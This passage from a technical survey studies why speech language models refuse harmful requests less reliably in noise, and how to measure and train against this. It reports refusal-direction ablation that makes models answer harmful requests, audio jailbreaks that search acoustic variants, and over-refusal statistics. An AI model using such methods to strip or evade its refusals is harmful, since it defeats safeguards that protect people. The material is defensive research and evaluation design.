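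This problem should again be fixed in the encoder or recogniser, because the language model in a cascade cannot distinguish an invented sentence from a spoken one. Aparin and colleagues adjusted the vectors inside Whisper's encoder and reduced the invention rate from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small increase in errors on real speech.

Retraining can also work, but one-sided examples can make the model miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose training had included non-speech audio. It wrote words for 9.3% of the non-speech sounds, but it recovered 41.1% of phrases that were actually spoken, compared with 68.0% for the model it was built on. Zolkepli then trained Whisper large-v3 on both non-speech audio and synthetic speech containing the phrases it tends to invent. In the best version, the share of real voice-free recordings that produced words fell from 99.9% to 47.8%,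 while the recovery of spoken phrases rose from 69.8% to 82.7%. Similarly, if every noisy example in refusal training is harmful, the model may learn to refuse noisy speech regardless of what is said.

### The right words in an unfamiliar form

Refusal might also fail when a speech language model has recognized every word correctly. The model's refusal training used mostly written text, and a noisy recording might produce activations (the vectors the model computes at each layer) that this training hardly covered.

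The refusal direction gives researchers a way to look for this. It is the direction in a model's activations that separates the requests it refuses from those it answers. For one layer, the formula is

r = (μᵣ − μₐ) / ‖μᵣ − μₐ‖,

where μᵣ is the average activation for refused requests, μₐ is the average for answered ones, and the denominator gives r a length of 1. Researchers usually average over harmful and harmless requests instead, since a well-trained model refuses most of the first and answers most of the second. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues found that text models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers removed the part of each activation that lay along r. Adding r made the models refuse harmless requests.

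In September 2026, Foo and Lee used this method to find out which components of a speech language model its refusals depend on. They paired 588 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subjects and converted them all to synthetic speech. For example, they paired a request to write malware with a question about how security teams contain it. For most models, they calculated the direction from some categories of harm and tested it on others.

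They measured a model's leaning towards refusal from the first word of its answer. Let P(refuse) be the total probability of openings such as "I'm" (as in "I'm sorry"), and P(comply) the total for openings such as "Sure". The margin is

G = log [P(refuse) / P(comply)].

At Qwen2.5-Omni's average margin of 6.85, a refusing start is about 940 times as likely as a complying one. Removing the direction at layer 16 of 28 lowered the average margin to −0.25, making a complying start slightly more likely. Removing the corresponding direction at the adapter changed the margin by only −0.013. The table shows the results for four models.

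| Model | Change in margin at the adapter | Change in margin at a later layer | Refusals that became harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | −0.013 | −7.10 (layer 16) | 75% |
| Voxtral | −0.004 | −5.56 (layer 18) | 49% |
| Ultravox | +0.40 | −7.69 (layer 20) | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | −0.07 | −6.03 (layer 20) | 0% |

The last column comes from removing the direction at the later layer. A fifth model, Audio Flamingo 3, showed the same pattern, but the size of its effect is not comparable to the other four because Foo and Lee calculated its direction from the same 41 requests they used for testing.

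In all five models, the margin depended most on middle-to-late layers of the language model. The direction was largely the same for text and speech. A direction calculated from written requests had 99% as much effect on Qwen2.5-Omni's spoken requests as one calculated from speech. This helps explain why refusal often carries over from text to clean speech.

*SARSteer* reports that the usual way of strengthening refusal in text models, with a direction based on harmful and safe requests, fails for audio, but its own solution uses a direction taken from written refusals. Both studies therefore support the idea that text-trained refusal can act on speech, though not every way of finding the direction works.

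Foo and Lee caution that their results do not show where a model computes refusal. Removing a direction shows that later steps need it, but an earlier layer may have produced it. At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, the activations already separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, yet removing the direction there had little effect, possibly because later layers restored it.

The audio may still matter despite the result at the adapter. In a small test, replacing the encoder's whole output with zeros lowered the margin by 4.7. Foo and Lee also averaged the adapter's activations over each clip, which could easily hide a signal carried by a single word such as "neighbour's".

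The size of the main effect is also uncertain. Only the harmless requests came from templates, so part of the direction may reflect phrasing. With naturally worded harmless requests, the effect at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79, but remained far larger than at layer 8.

In *SEE*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) added noise, unlike Foo and Lee, and measured how far it shifted the activations of three speech language models. They identified directions that are prominent for pure noise but barely present for clean requests, then scored how strongly a recording activates them. Clean audio scored 1.2. At an SNR of 0 dB, the score was 1.5 with shower noise, 2.3 with crowd noise and 2.8 with machinery. Noises of equal power can therefore shift a model's activations by very different amounts.

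Higher scores went with worse answers, though this is partly because louder noise affects both. The shift itself also seems to make answers worse. The stronger evidence for this is that subtracting the noise component inside the model improved accuracy by 6.7% over existing methods of cleaning the audio.

Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary tasks rather than refusal, and a shift does not necessarily weaken refusal. If h is the activation for a clean request and noise changes it by d, its position along the refusal direction becomes

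(h + d) · r = h · r + d · r.

Refusal weakens only if d · r is negative. If d · r is zero, refusal doesn't change, and if it is positive, the model becomes more likely to refuse. A difference in sign could explain why the same noise raised harmful compliance in SALMONN, whose layers kept altered recordings apart from the originals, and lowered it in Qwen2-Audio. No one has measured d · r for either model.

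A single refusal direction may also miss part of the problem. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that text models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Noise could interfere at either step, so a test should measure both.

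If a shift is the cause, refusal training on noisy speech should be the most direct repair, because it covers the activations that text training missed. A better encoder could also help by giving noisy and clean requests similar vectors. A lower word error rate would not prove that the vectors had become similar, since the model already had the right words. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) suggests that the connection between encoder and language model also matters. In Audio Flamingo 3, audio enters far from the region where text training set the refusal boundary, whereas in Qwen2.5-Omni the audio and text regions overlap.

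Evidence conflicts on how much it would help to align speech representations more closely with text. *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) found that models lose less accuracy on speech when they represent speech and text more similarly, and that improving the alignment can improve their answers. But according to *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026), the representations can match closely while the answers still differ, partly because of what happens in the late layers. Refusal also depends on later layers, so an encoder that makes noisy speech resemble text may not be enough to preserve it.

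More refusal training on text might help by giving the model a larger margin to lose. Ultravox had an average margin of 13.12, almost twice Qwen2.5-Omni's, and gave far fewer harmful answers when Foo and Lee removed the direction. But DeSTA2.5-Audio gave no harmful answers with a margin of 8.18, so margin size doesn't fully explain the results.

### Sound that disturbs a written task

Noise might disturb a model even when it has received the request perfectly. Li, Lin and Lee (2025), in *When Silence Matters*, tested this by giving six open models irrelevant audio along with written questions from standard tests of arithmetic, science and general academic knowledge. The audio was either five seconds of silence or faint random noise, or an everyday sound such as rain.

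Accuracy fell only a little on average, but many individual answers changed. Li and colleagues measured this with the influence rate:

influence rate = (answers that became correct + answers that became wrong) / all questions

Qwen2.5-Omni-3B answered 79.15% of the arithmetic questions correctly both with no audio and with silence. But its influence rate was 10.16%, which means that about 5% of its answers changed from wrong to right and another 5% from right to wrong. Phi-4-Multimodal was less stable. Random noise lowered its science score from 78.8% to 74.4%, with an influence rate of 16.6%.

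If refusal behaves similarly, noise could change which harmful requests a model answers without changing its harmful-compliance rate. A developer would notice this only by comparing the answers request by request. The changes would probably affect borderline requests most, because a small disturbance is unlikely to reverse a decision with odds of several hundred to one.

The figures may exaggerate the effect of noise on spoken requests. For Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, adding silence to a written arithmetic question changed whether the answer was correct in 10.2% of cases, but replacing the silence with noise did so in only 5.7%. Much of the disturbance seems to come from the presence of any audio, which a spoken request always includes. The content of the audio still matters, since longer or louder noise did more harm.

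A better encoder is unlikely to fix this by recognising more words, since silence contains none. The system could, however, discard stretches without speech before they reach the language model. More refusal training on text could leave fewer requests near the boundary between refusing and answering. Refusal training on noisy speech could teach the model to ignore the noise, provided the training also includes harmless noisy requests. In Li and colleagues' tests, telling the models to focus on useful input had small and inconsistent effects. Taking a majority vote over eight answers worked better, cutting Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's influence rate with silence from 10.2% to 4.3%, but it requires generating every answer eight times. Larger models were generally more stable.

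### Telling the failures apart

To find the cause of a failure, a developer can start with requests that a speech language model refuses in clean speech but answers in noise. Repeating both versions several times would first rule out ordinary randomness. The developer can then give the model the request in two other forms. One is a written transcript of the noisy recording, made by the model itself. The other is the correct written request with the noise attached as a separate audio clip. Each cause predicts a different pattern:

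| Cause of the harmful answer | Transcript of the noisy recording | Correct text with separate noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost or invented words | Model answers | Model refuses |
| Shifted activations | Model refuses | Model refuses |
| Disturbance by irrelevant sound | Model refuses | Model sometimes answers |

A model may recover more words when asked to transcribe than when asked to answer, so the transcript is an imperfect record of what it used to answer. A second check is to give the noisy recording to a cascade built on the same language model, as in Billa's study. If the cascade refuses, enough of the words were recoverable to prompt a refusal. The same tests work in reverse for harmless requests that the model refuses only in noise.

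A developer could test more directly whether shifted activations caused a failure to refuse. After Foo and Lee removed the refusal direction from Qwen2.5-Omni, they restored each request's original position along it, a single number, and recovered 95% of the lost margin. A developer could similarly give a noisy request the position of its clean version. If the model then refuses, the shift along that direction caused the failure. If it still answers, the noise must have caused the failure in some other way.

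## How to score refusal across acoustic conditions

Word error rate almost always rises as the sound gets worse, so a higher number reliably means a worse result. A lower harmful-compliance rate doesn't reliably mean a better one, because an assistant that understands nothing in loud noise also answers nothing harmful and gets a perfect score. A recogniser also has only one correct transcript to match, while an assistant can respond acceptably to a harmful request with a refusal, a safe partial answer or a request to repeat it. Covering all this takes a small set of numbers rather than one.

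### Separating understanding from refusal

Suppose a developer plays 200 harmful requests to an assistant, first as clean speech and then with noise at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0 dB. The results below are invented.

| | Clean speech | 0 dB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests | 200 | 200 |
| Requests the assistant understood | 196 | 120 |
| Harmful answers | 20 | 18 |
| Harmful answers as a share of all requests | 10.0% | 9.0% |
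| Harmful answers as a share of understood requests | 10.2% | 15.0% |

By the raw rate, the assistant seems slightly safer in noise. But it understood 76 fewer requests, and it gave harmful answers to a larger share of those it did understand. The formula that connects the two rates is

raw rate = u × h + (1 − u) × m,

where u is the share of requests that the assistant understands, h is its harmful-compliance rate on those requests, and m is its harmful-compliance rate on the requests it misunderstands. In the example m is zero, so the raw rate at 0 dB is 0.6 × 15%, or 9%.

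In practice m can be above zero. If noise hides "neighbour's" in the café question from earlier, the assistant misunderstands the request and still explains how to get into the house. If that happened with 4 of the 80 misunderstood requests, m would be 5% and the raw rate would be 11%. The rate among understood requests would stay at 15% because it excludes these cases. A developer needs both rates because the raw one measures how often people get harmful answers, and the adjusted one measures how well refusal works when the assistant understands the request.

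Aloufi and colleagues published something close to the adjusted rate. They sort answers into refusals, harmless answers, risky answers with warnings, and harmful answers, and calculate each share only over the requests the model understood. On clean synthetic speech, Phi-4-Multimodal refused 50.0% of these requests and gave risky or harmful answers to 9.9%. Qwen2-Audio refused 46.2% and gave risky or harmful answers to 11.4%. Most of the answers that weren't refusals were harmless, so counting them all as failures would have made both models' failure rates about five times as high.

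### How to tell whether a model understood

Aloufi and colleagues count a request as understood if the model's response addresses its intent. This works for a detailed answer, but a short refusal such as "I can't help with that" doesn't show whether the model understood the whole request or caught only one alarming word. The second case is probably more common in noise, so the developer needs to test understanding separately on the same recording.

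Some models understand speech that they can't transcribe, so a failed transcript doesn't prove that the model failed to understand. *SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) tested nine speech language models and found that one of them, SALMONN, scored an average of 3.8% on transcription in five languages. Yet SALMONN matched 54% of spoken sentences to the right one of seven topics, where guessing would get about 14%.

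Models can also refuse to transcribe. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) tested models on recordings of people with impaired speech. When the prompt included clinical details about the speaker, Gemma-4-12B refused to transcribe about 24% of the recordings, up from 2.4% without the details. It refused 52% of short recordings such as commands to a digital assistant, apparently because it treated them as requests to itself. A harmful request seems at least as likely to trigger this kind of refusal, and the developer would then wrongly record the request as misunderstood.

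A multiple-choice question about the request avoids some of these problems. For the café question, the options could be that the speaker wants to enter their own house, a neighbour's house, a car or an office. The wrong options should include the harmless request that the model is most likely to hear instead because of the noise. Some correct answers will be guesses, so with four options, a model that answers 70% of the questions correctly has probably understood about (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 60%, of the requests. To find out which requests it understood, the developer can ask several differently worded questions about each recording.

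It also helps to have people listen to a sample of the recordings. If they can't make out a request either, the model's failure to understand it is weak evidence about the model's ability.

### Comparing the same requests

The requests that a model understands in noise are not a random sample. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tests audio models as judges of unsafe conversations, reports that two versions of Whisper made noticeably more errors on synthetic speech about self-harm than on most other unsafe subjects. If an assistant has the same difficulty, noise will make it misunderstand a larger share of self-harm requests than of others. The harmful-compliance rate among the requests it understands could then change even if the assistant treated every request as before.

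In the invented example, this could account for the whole increase from 10.2% to 15%. Suppose the assistant also understood all 120 requests in clean speech and gave harmful answers to 17 of them. The rate for these requests would then have risen only from 14.2% to 15%, and they would just be the ones the assistant refuses least reliably. If it had given only 6 harmful answers in clean speech, the rate would have tripled, from 5% to 15%. The table above is consistent with both cases.

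To measure how noise affects refusal, a developer can compare responses to the same requests in clean and noisy speech, using only requests that the assistant understood in both. The developer then counts how many responses changed from a refusal in clean speech to a harmful answer in noise, and how many changed the other way. Suppose the counts are 14 and 2. If noise had no effect, changes in both directions would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time.

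This comparison still leaves out the 80 requests that the assistant misunderstood at 0 dB, which may include the most dangerous ones. The raw rate includes them, which is another reason to report both.

### How *SpeechJBB* scores comprehension and safety together

Ceccatelli and colleagues used 100 harmless requests as a control for 100 harmful ones on matching subjects, which avoids the need for a decision about each request. They translated the requests into four languages and converted them to synthetic speech. Some versions mixed two languages in one sentence, as bilingual people often do, which makes the speech harder to understand. GPT-4.1 judged each response to be a refusal, a harmful answer or a deflection, meaning an irrelevant reply that neither refuses nor helps.

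The harmless requests show how much comprehension suffers. If models only understood less, they should answer fewer harmful and harmless requests. The table gives the averages for the nine models.

| | One language | Two languages, neither English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests refused | 81.5% | 69.8% |
| Harmful requests deflected | 2.0% | 9.3% |
| Harmful requests answered | 16.4% | 20.9% |
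| Harmless requests answered | 70.9% | 55.7% |
| Harmless requests deflected | 4.6% | 16.7% |

The models understood mixed speech less well than speech in a single language, since they answered fewer harmless requests and deflected more. But they also answered more harmful requests, which poorer comprehension alone would not explain. Dividing the rate of harmful requests answered by the rate of harmless requests answered roughly adjusts for comprehension. For every 100 harmless requests they answered, the models answered 23 harmful ones in a single language and 38 in mixed speech. The difference looks much smaller in the raw rates for harmful requests, which were 16.4% and 20.9%.

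The control also helps to interpret SALMONN's results. Its harmful-compliance rate fell from 24.8% to 10.7% in mixed speech, but it refused 61.8% of harmless requests even in a single language, so its refusals are weak evidence that it recognised harm. Separate tests of general ability would not have been enough, because Voxtral solved 72.9% of spoken arithmetic problems, among the better results, yet had the highest harmful-compliance rate, 48.3% on average.

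Ceccatelli and colleagues used only clean speech and left background noise to later work, but their design would suit noise with two changes. First, empty responses should have their own label. They count these as refusals, but in noise an empty response may mean that the model detected no speech. Second, the judge should be checked against human raters in every condition. Its labels matched theirs on 85% of a sample overall, but on only 76.7% of responses to mixed speech. When the raters disagreed with each other, it was almost always about whether a response was a deflection or a harmful answer, and noise is likely to produce more of these borderline responses. Refusals and harmful answers were confused in only 0.6% of comparisons.

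### Refusal as detection with two errors

An assistant that refuses some requests is in effect a detector of harmful ones. Answering a harmful request is a miss, and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm. Many detectors calculate a score and act when it passes a threshold. Foo and Lee's refusal margin can serve as such a score, with a threshold of roughly zero. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, so measuring only one can make a change of threshold look like an improvement.

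In one experiment, Ceccatelli and colleagues told models to work out and confirm the speaker's intent before answering. GPT-4o's refusal rate rose by 1.6 percentage points to 88.2% on harmful requests, and by 78.5 points to 89.3% on harmless ones. With the instruction, it refused harmless requests slightly more often than harmful ones, but a test with only harmful requests would have shown a small gain in safety.

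*AOR-Bench* combines the two errors into one score. If T is the share of harmful requests refused and O is the share of harmless requests refused, the score is

2T(1 − O) / (T + 1 − O).

This is the harmonic mean of T and 1 − O, which is low if either of them is low. It helps identify a model that refuses everything, but models with very different error rates can get similar scores. MiMo-Audio and MiMo-V2-Omni scored 54.8 and 55.7 out of 100, although MiMo-Audio refused 18.0% of the harmless requests and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. The formula implies that they refused about 41% and 57% of the harmful ones. A developer choosing between them would want to know about these differences, so reports should give the two error rates separately.

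### Why a threshold set on clean speech can fail

Researchers in speaker verification have studied this problem for years. A speaker verification system tests whether two recordings come from the same person, for example when a bank checks a caller's identity. It scores each pair of recordings and accepts the caller if the score is high enough.

Ferrer, McLaren and Brümmer (2021), in *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions*, explain that a speech recogniser usually still returns a reasonable transcript in an unfamiliar condition, whereas a speaker verification system can make worse-than-random decisions. Its scores often still separate the right callers from the wrong ones, but the condition has shifted or stretched them all, so the old threshold falls in the wrong place. Short recordings, a distant microphone and a change of language can each cause this.

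The same thing could happen to refusal. Suppose, as an invented example, that in clean speech harmful requests score 4 on average and harmless ones −4, both in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. If the assistant refuses requests that score above 0, it misses 2.3% of harmful requests and refuses 2.3% of harmless ones. If noise then lowers every score by 3, it misses 31% of harmful requests and refuses almost no harmless ones. The assistant can still tell the two kinds of request apart as well as before, and lowering the threshold to −3 would restore both error rates to 2.3%.

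Noise could also bring the two groups' average scores closer together or spread out the scores within each group. If the standard deviation doubled to 4 and the averages stayed at 4 and −4, the assistant would get 16% of each group wrong at the old threshold, and moving the threshold would reduce errors in one group only by increasing them in the other. Measuring Foo and Lee's margin on harmful and harmless requests in each condition would show which of these problems a model has.

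### Calibration by condition

Instead of moving the threshold, speaker verification systems usually convert the score s into a log-likelihood ratio:

l = αs + β

For refusal, l would be the logarithm of how many times more likely the score is for a harmful request than for a harmless one. The developer finds α and β from labelled examples, a step called calibration. In the bell-curve example, α is 2 in both conditions, while β is 0 in clean speech and 6 in the noise that lowers every score by 3.

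Once l is correct, the threshold depends only on what the errors cost and how common harmful requests are. It is best to refuse when

l > log(cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) − log(harmful requests / harmless requests).

If one request in 1,000 is harmful and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is log(1/100) − log(1/999), or about 2.3. The assistant should refuse when the score is at least ten times as likely for a harmful request as for a harmless one. *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?* (2021) points out that the second ratio, the prior odds, depends entirely on the application and can't be learned from the usual training data. For refusal, these odds might also vary by condition, since people who want harmful answers would favour any condition in which the assistant is lenient.

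Calibrating by condition can help a lot. In *Toward Fail-Safe Speaker Recognition*, Ferrer, Nandwana and colleagues tested recordings that included babble noise, reverberation and a mobile phone codec, and measured the quality of the calibrated scores with a cost function. With a single calibration for all recordings, the cost in the worst condition was about 151% higher than with a calibration made for that condition. That condition was a set of interviews with no added distortion, so a compromise across many conditions can harm the easy recordings most. Calibrating each comparison with recordings from similar conditions, when these were available, removed nearly all the extra cost in most conditions.

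Other systems estimate the condition from the audio. *Language-Invariant Multilingual Speaker Verification for the TidyVoice 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes one that calculates its final score from the original score and the length and SNR of both recordings. According to *The IDLAB VoxSRC-20 Submission* (2020), adding such measures has the same effect as using a different threshold in each condition. Calibration can also make the choice of threshold matter less. *Quantization-Based Score Calibration for Few-Shot Keyword Spotting with Dynamic Time Warping* (2025) found that, when detecting keywords in noise, small errors in the threshold caused large losses without calibration but not with it.

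The problem is not fully solved even in speaker verification. Li and Lee (2026), in *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Back-End for Speaker Verification*, still say that the reliability of the underlying voice measurements varies with duration, noise and channel. They propose carrying an estimate of that uncertainty through every later step.

Refusal is harder to calibrate because a language model doesn't normally have a threshold that the developer can adjust. Changing the prompt or the model's activations can have a similar effect, but it is less precise. When *AOR-Bench* shifted activations to reduce over-refusal in three models, refusals of harmful requests could also fall, and the combined score declined. A separate guard classifier that produces a score would be easier to calibrate. Even without calibration, a developer needs both error rates in every condition to see whether the threshold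 has moved.

### Over-refusal and asking to repeat

The test therefore needs harmless requests in the same acoustic conditions as the harmful ones. Some should be ordinary questions and others should sound harmful, because models often wrongly refuse the second kind even in good conditions. The 12 models in *AOR-Bench* refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of requests that sounded harmful but were innocent in context.

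That context came from background audio, so adding noise to a test can change whether a request is harmful. Human raters judged 92.0% of a sample of the spoken requests harmful on their own, but judged 95.3% of them harmless with the background included. For example, adding kitchen sounds to a request about killing something quickly may turn it into a question about cooking lobster. It is safer to use noise that gives no clue to the speaker's purpose, and to check the labels again after adding it.

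The judge should score asking the speaker to repeat a request as a separate outcome. Counting it as a refusal will make noise seem to improve safety, and counting it as a failure to answer will favour models that guess. Asking is often the best response to speech that nobody could understand. *AnchorPrompt* (2026) reports that developers can train models to decline in such cases with almost no effect on clean speech.

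*Toward Fail-Safe Speaker Recognition* describes a close parallel in speaker verification, a system that declines to calibrate a score when it can't find enough recordings from similar conditions. The paper reports the cost over only the comparisons the system accepted, along with the share it rejected. The share rejected is needed because a system could get a low cost by rejecting every difficult comparison. Similarly, an assistant could avoid harmful answers by asking everyone in a noisy room to repeat themselves, so how often it asks this after harmless requests matters too.

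A request to repeat also gives the speaker another attempt, so the test should continue with a second recording of the same request and score the final response. If an assistant asks for repetition on 40 of 200 harmful requests and then gives 6 harmful answers on the second attempt, those 6 count toward its raw rate.

### How many requests a test needs

A word error rate from 262 ordinary sentences is based on a few thousand words, but a harmful-compliance rate from 262 requests is based on only 262 decisions, so one answer moves it by 0.4 percentage points. Cheng and colleagues' test of GPT-4o-Audio could settle little at this size. It found two harmful answers to the original recordings and four in crowd noise. The 95% Wilson interval, a range for the true rate that works well with small counts, is 0.2% to 2.7% for the original recordings and 0.6% to 3.9% for crowd noise. Ceccatelli and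 colleagues report Wilson intervals for each of their harmful-compliance rates, which is good practice.

A model that gives no harmful answers to n requests could still have a true harmful-answer rate as high as about 3/n. For the open model that refused all 520 requests in clean speech, that upper limit is about 0.6%.

Even the rise from 10.2% to 15% in the invented example could easily be chance if the developer compares only the two totals. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result when the true rate rises from 10% to 15%, the developer would need about 680 understood requests in each condition. If the assistant understands only 60% of requests at 0 dB, the test would have to start with more than 1,100. Comparing each request's outcomes in the two conditions takes fewer requests. If noise changed 7% of the outcomes from safe to harmful and 2% from harmful to safe, about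 280 requests understood in both conditions would be enough.

Playing each request several times doesn't replace testing more requests. Ten answers to one request about breaking into a house are little evidence of how the model treats fraud. The intervals should therefore use the request as the unit, however many answers it gets.

### Average or worst condition

Suppose 90% of requests come from quiet rooms, where an assistant's harmful-compliance rate is 2%, and 10% come from noisy ones, where it is 15%. The average over all requests is 3.3%, but the rate is 15% for someone who deliberately goes to a noisy room.

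Someone seeking a harmful answer can also keep trying. If an assistant has a 2% chance of giving a harmful answer and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 50 tries is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Real tries are correlated, because the model and the request stay the same. If the 2% came entirely from requests that get a harmful answer every time, 50 tries would succeed no more often than one. Developers can measure where a model falls between these extremes by repeating each request and reporting how many requests get at least one harmful answer. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, found that searching over acoustic versions of a request raises harmful compliance above the rate for a single try.

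*Toward Fail-Safe Speaker Recognition* offers a practical way to use both the average and the worst case. When two versions of the system had similar average costs, the researchers chose the one that did better in its worst condition, even if its average cost was slightly higher.

The worst result in a test of many conditions is partly due to chance, however. If an assistant had a true rate of 5% in each of 20 conditions, and the developer tested 200 different requests in each, the highest measured rate would typically be about 8%. The developer should therefore retest the apparent worst condition with new requests before concluding that it is worse than the others.

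### A table for reporting results

The table below shows these measurements for one assistant, using invented results. Its refusal training included clean speech, café noise at 10 dB and recorded telephone calls, and its users mostly speak to it in kitchens or by telephone. Each row covers 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests. The number in brackets is how many harmful answers the assistant gave when the requests it understood in that row were repeated in clean speech. For simplicity, the assistant gave harmful answers only to requests it understood.

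The matched rows show whether training worked, and the held-out rows show whether it generalised. The deployment-matched rows are the best guide to what users will experience. Developers should also use held-out conditions to choose between versions of a model. Ferrer and colleagues found that versions of their system chosen only on familiar conditions did extremely badly on unfamiliar ones. When they added the two unfamiliar datasets to the training data instead, results on the final tests got worse. A developer therefore needs some held-out conditions for choosing a model and others for the final report.

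| Acoustic condition | Type of test | Harmful requests understood | Harmful answers (same requests in clean speech) | Rate among understood | Harmful: asked to repeat | Harmless: refused | Harmless: asked to repeat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean, close microphone | Matched | 196 | 20 | 10.2% | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Café noise, 10 dB | Matched | 180 | 18 (17) | 10.0% | 9 | 9 | 8 |
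| Telephone calls | Matched and deployment-matched | 184 | 20 (19) | 10.9% | 7 | 10 | 6 |
| Café noise, 0 dB | Held-out | 120 | 18 (6) | 15.0% | 40 | 14 | 43 |
| Simulated reverberation | Held-out | 170 | 24 (14) | 14.1% | 12 | 11 | 13 |
| Real kitchens, talker 3 metres away | Held-out and deployment-matched | 150 | 24 (10) | 16.0% | 22 | 17 | 25 |

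## Training refusal on varied acoustic conditions

When tests show that refusal weakens in noisy or reverberant rooms, the obvious remedy is multi-condition training, borrowed from speech recognition. Nobody seems to have published a full trial of it for refusal under ordinary noise, but several studies have tried parts of it. They suggest that it could work if developers are very careful with the harmless examples.

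### A recipe for refusal

A developer could adapt the method as follows:

1. Write harmful requests and pair each with a harmless one in nearly the same words. "How do I get into my neighbour's house without a key?" could go with "How do I get into my own house without a key?"
2. Record both with the same range of voices, or synthesise both with the same software.
3. Pass both through the same acoustic conditions, using the augmentation procedure described earlier, and keep a clean copy of each.
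4. Give every recording the answer the assistant should produce, which may be a refusal, a helpful answer or a request to repeat.
5. Mix in ordinary tasks, so that the model keeps its other abilities.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, tested the pairing in step 1 on three generations of Qwen audio models, without noise. They took 700 harmful questions, had GPT-4 change a few words in each to make it harmless, and converted everything to synthetic speech. For comparison, they trained the same models on the harmful questions with unrelated harmless ones. Qwen-Audio refused 7.8% of harmless test questions after training on the matched pairs, against 18.1% with the unrelated questions, but it also complied with more harmful ones, 7.6% against 2.1%. In the newer Qwen2.5-Omni, both differences were about two percentage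 points or less.

Step 4 is harder for refusal than for speech recognition. If noise masks "neighbour's" in one recording and "own" in the other, the two sound almost the same, but the original label is a refusal for one and instructions for the other, so no model can match both. For both recordings, the model should instead be trained to ask whose house it is or to ask the person to repeat the request. A recogniser could flag recordings in which the distinguishing word is inaudible, and people could check a sample of them. A fixed noise limit would be simpler but cruder, because some noises mask far more words than others at the same signal-to-noise ratio (SNR).

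### The loss

The loss extends the multi-condition objective for speech recognition and keeps its symbols. Each xᵢ is now the clean recording of a harmful or harmless request, and yᵢ(c), the right answer to that request in acoustic condition c, replaces the transcript. Training looks for the model settings θ that minimise

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_c q(c) × [−log p(yᵢ(c) | T(xᵢ, c), θ) + λ gᵢ(c) Dᵢ(c)].

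The first term in the brackets is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, applied to distorted speech. The second is a consistency penalty. Dᵢ(c) measures how far the model's predictions for the noisy recording differ from a frozen copy of the original model's predictions for the clean recording. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and gᵢ(c) is a switch equal to 1 or 0.

The usual choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P gives the frozen copy's probability for each possible next piece of the answer, and Q gives the probability from the model in training, it is

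KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P / Q),

averaged over the pieces of the answer. Suppose an answer can begin in only two ways, with a refusal or with compliance, and the frozen copy gives refusal a probability of 0.95. If the noisy version gives it 0.90, the penalty is 0.02. If noise has lowered it to 0.60, the penalty is 0.33.

Such a penalty needs no written answer, so a developer can apply it to any clean recording. Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja (2025) applied the idea earlier to text models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to behave the same with and without irrelevant cues in the prompt, using its own answers as targets. One advantage they give is that these targets stay up to date with the developer's rules for refusal, while a fixed set of written answers can become outdated.

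The switch is there because the frozen copy makes mistakes. If it answers a harmful request in clean speech, an unconditional penalty would teach the model to answer it in noise too. *EchoDistill* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar safeguard. It trains models on noisy audio to match a frozen copy that receives clean audio, and adds a bonus for agreement only when the answer is correct. The switch should also be off when the right answer changes, for example because noise has hidden the decisive word.

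*EchoDistill* also shows why agreement between noisy and clean answers is a poor measure of success. On questions about everyday sounds at −10 dB, the method raised Step-Audio-2-mini's agreement from 70.4% to 80.1% but its accuracy only from 63.5% to 63.7%, so the model had mostly become more consistent in its errors. Across speech, music and other sounds, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy in noise rose from 59.3% to 62.9%, and the other two models gained less than a point. Luo and colleagues found improvements under added noises that were absent from training, but no reliable improvement under distortions that do more than add sound. Reverberation and codecs are distortions of this kind, so the training data probably needs to include them specifically, as it did reverberation for Mitra and Franco's recogniser.

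### Keeping noise from becoming a cue

A recogniser gains nothing by learning that a recording is noisy, because the noise does not tell it which words to write. A model learning to refuse can gain a great deal if the harmful examples are noisier than the harmless ones. Bayes' rule shows how much:

log odds(harmful | words, noise) = log odds(harmful | words) + log [P(noise | harmful) / P(noise | harmless)].

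This form assumes that the noise does not depend on the words among harmful requests or among harmless ones. Suppose 90% of the harmful training examples contain noise and 10% of the harmless ones do. Noise then multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by 9, and quiet divides them by 9. A request that seems 25% likely to be harmful from its words becomes 75% likely in noise, so the model will refuse many harmless requests in cafés. In a quiet room, the model will answer some harmful requests, because one that seems 75% likely to be harmful from its words falls to 25%. The last term is zero only if harmful and harmless requests are equally likely to contain noise. This must hold for each type of noise, since a model could learn that reverberation means harm and traffic doesn't.

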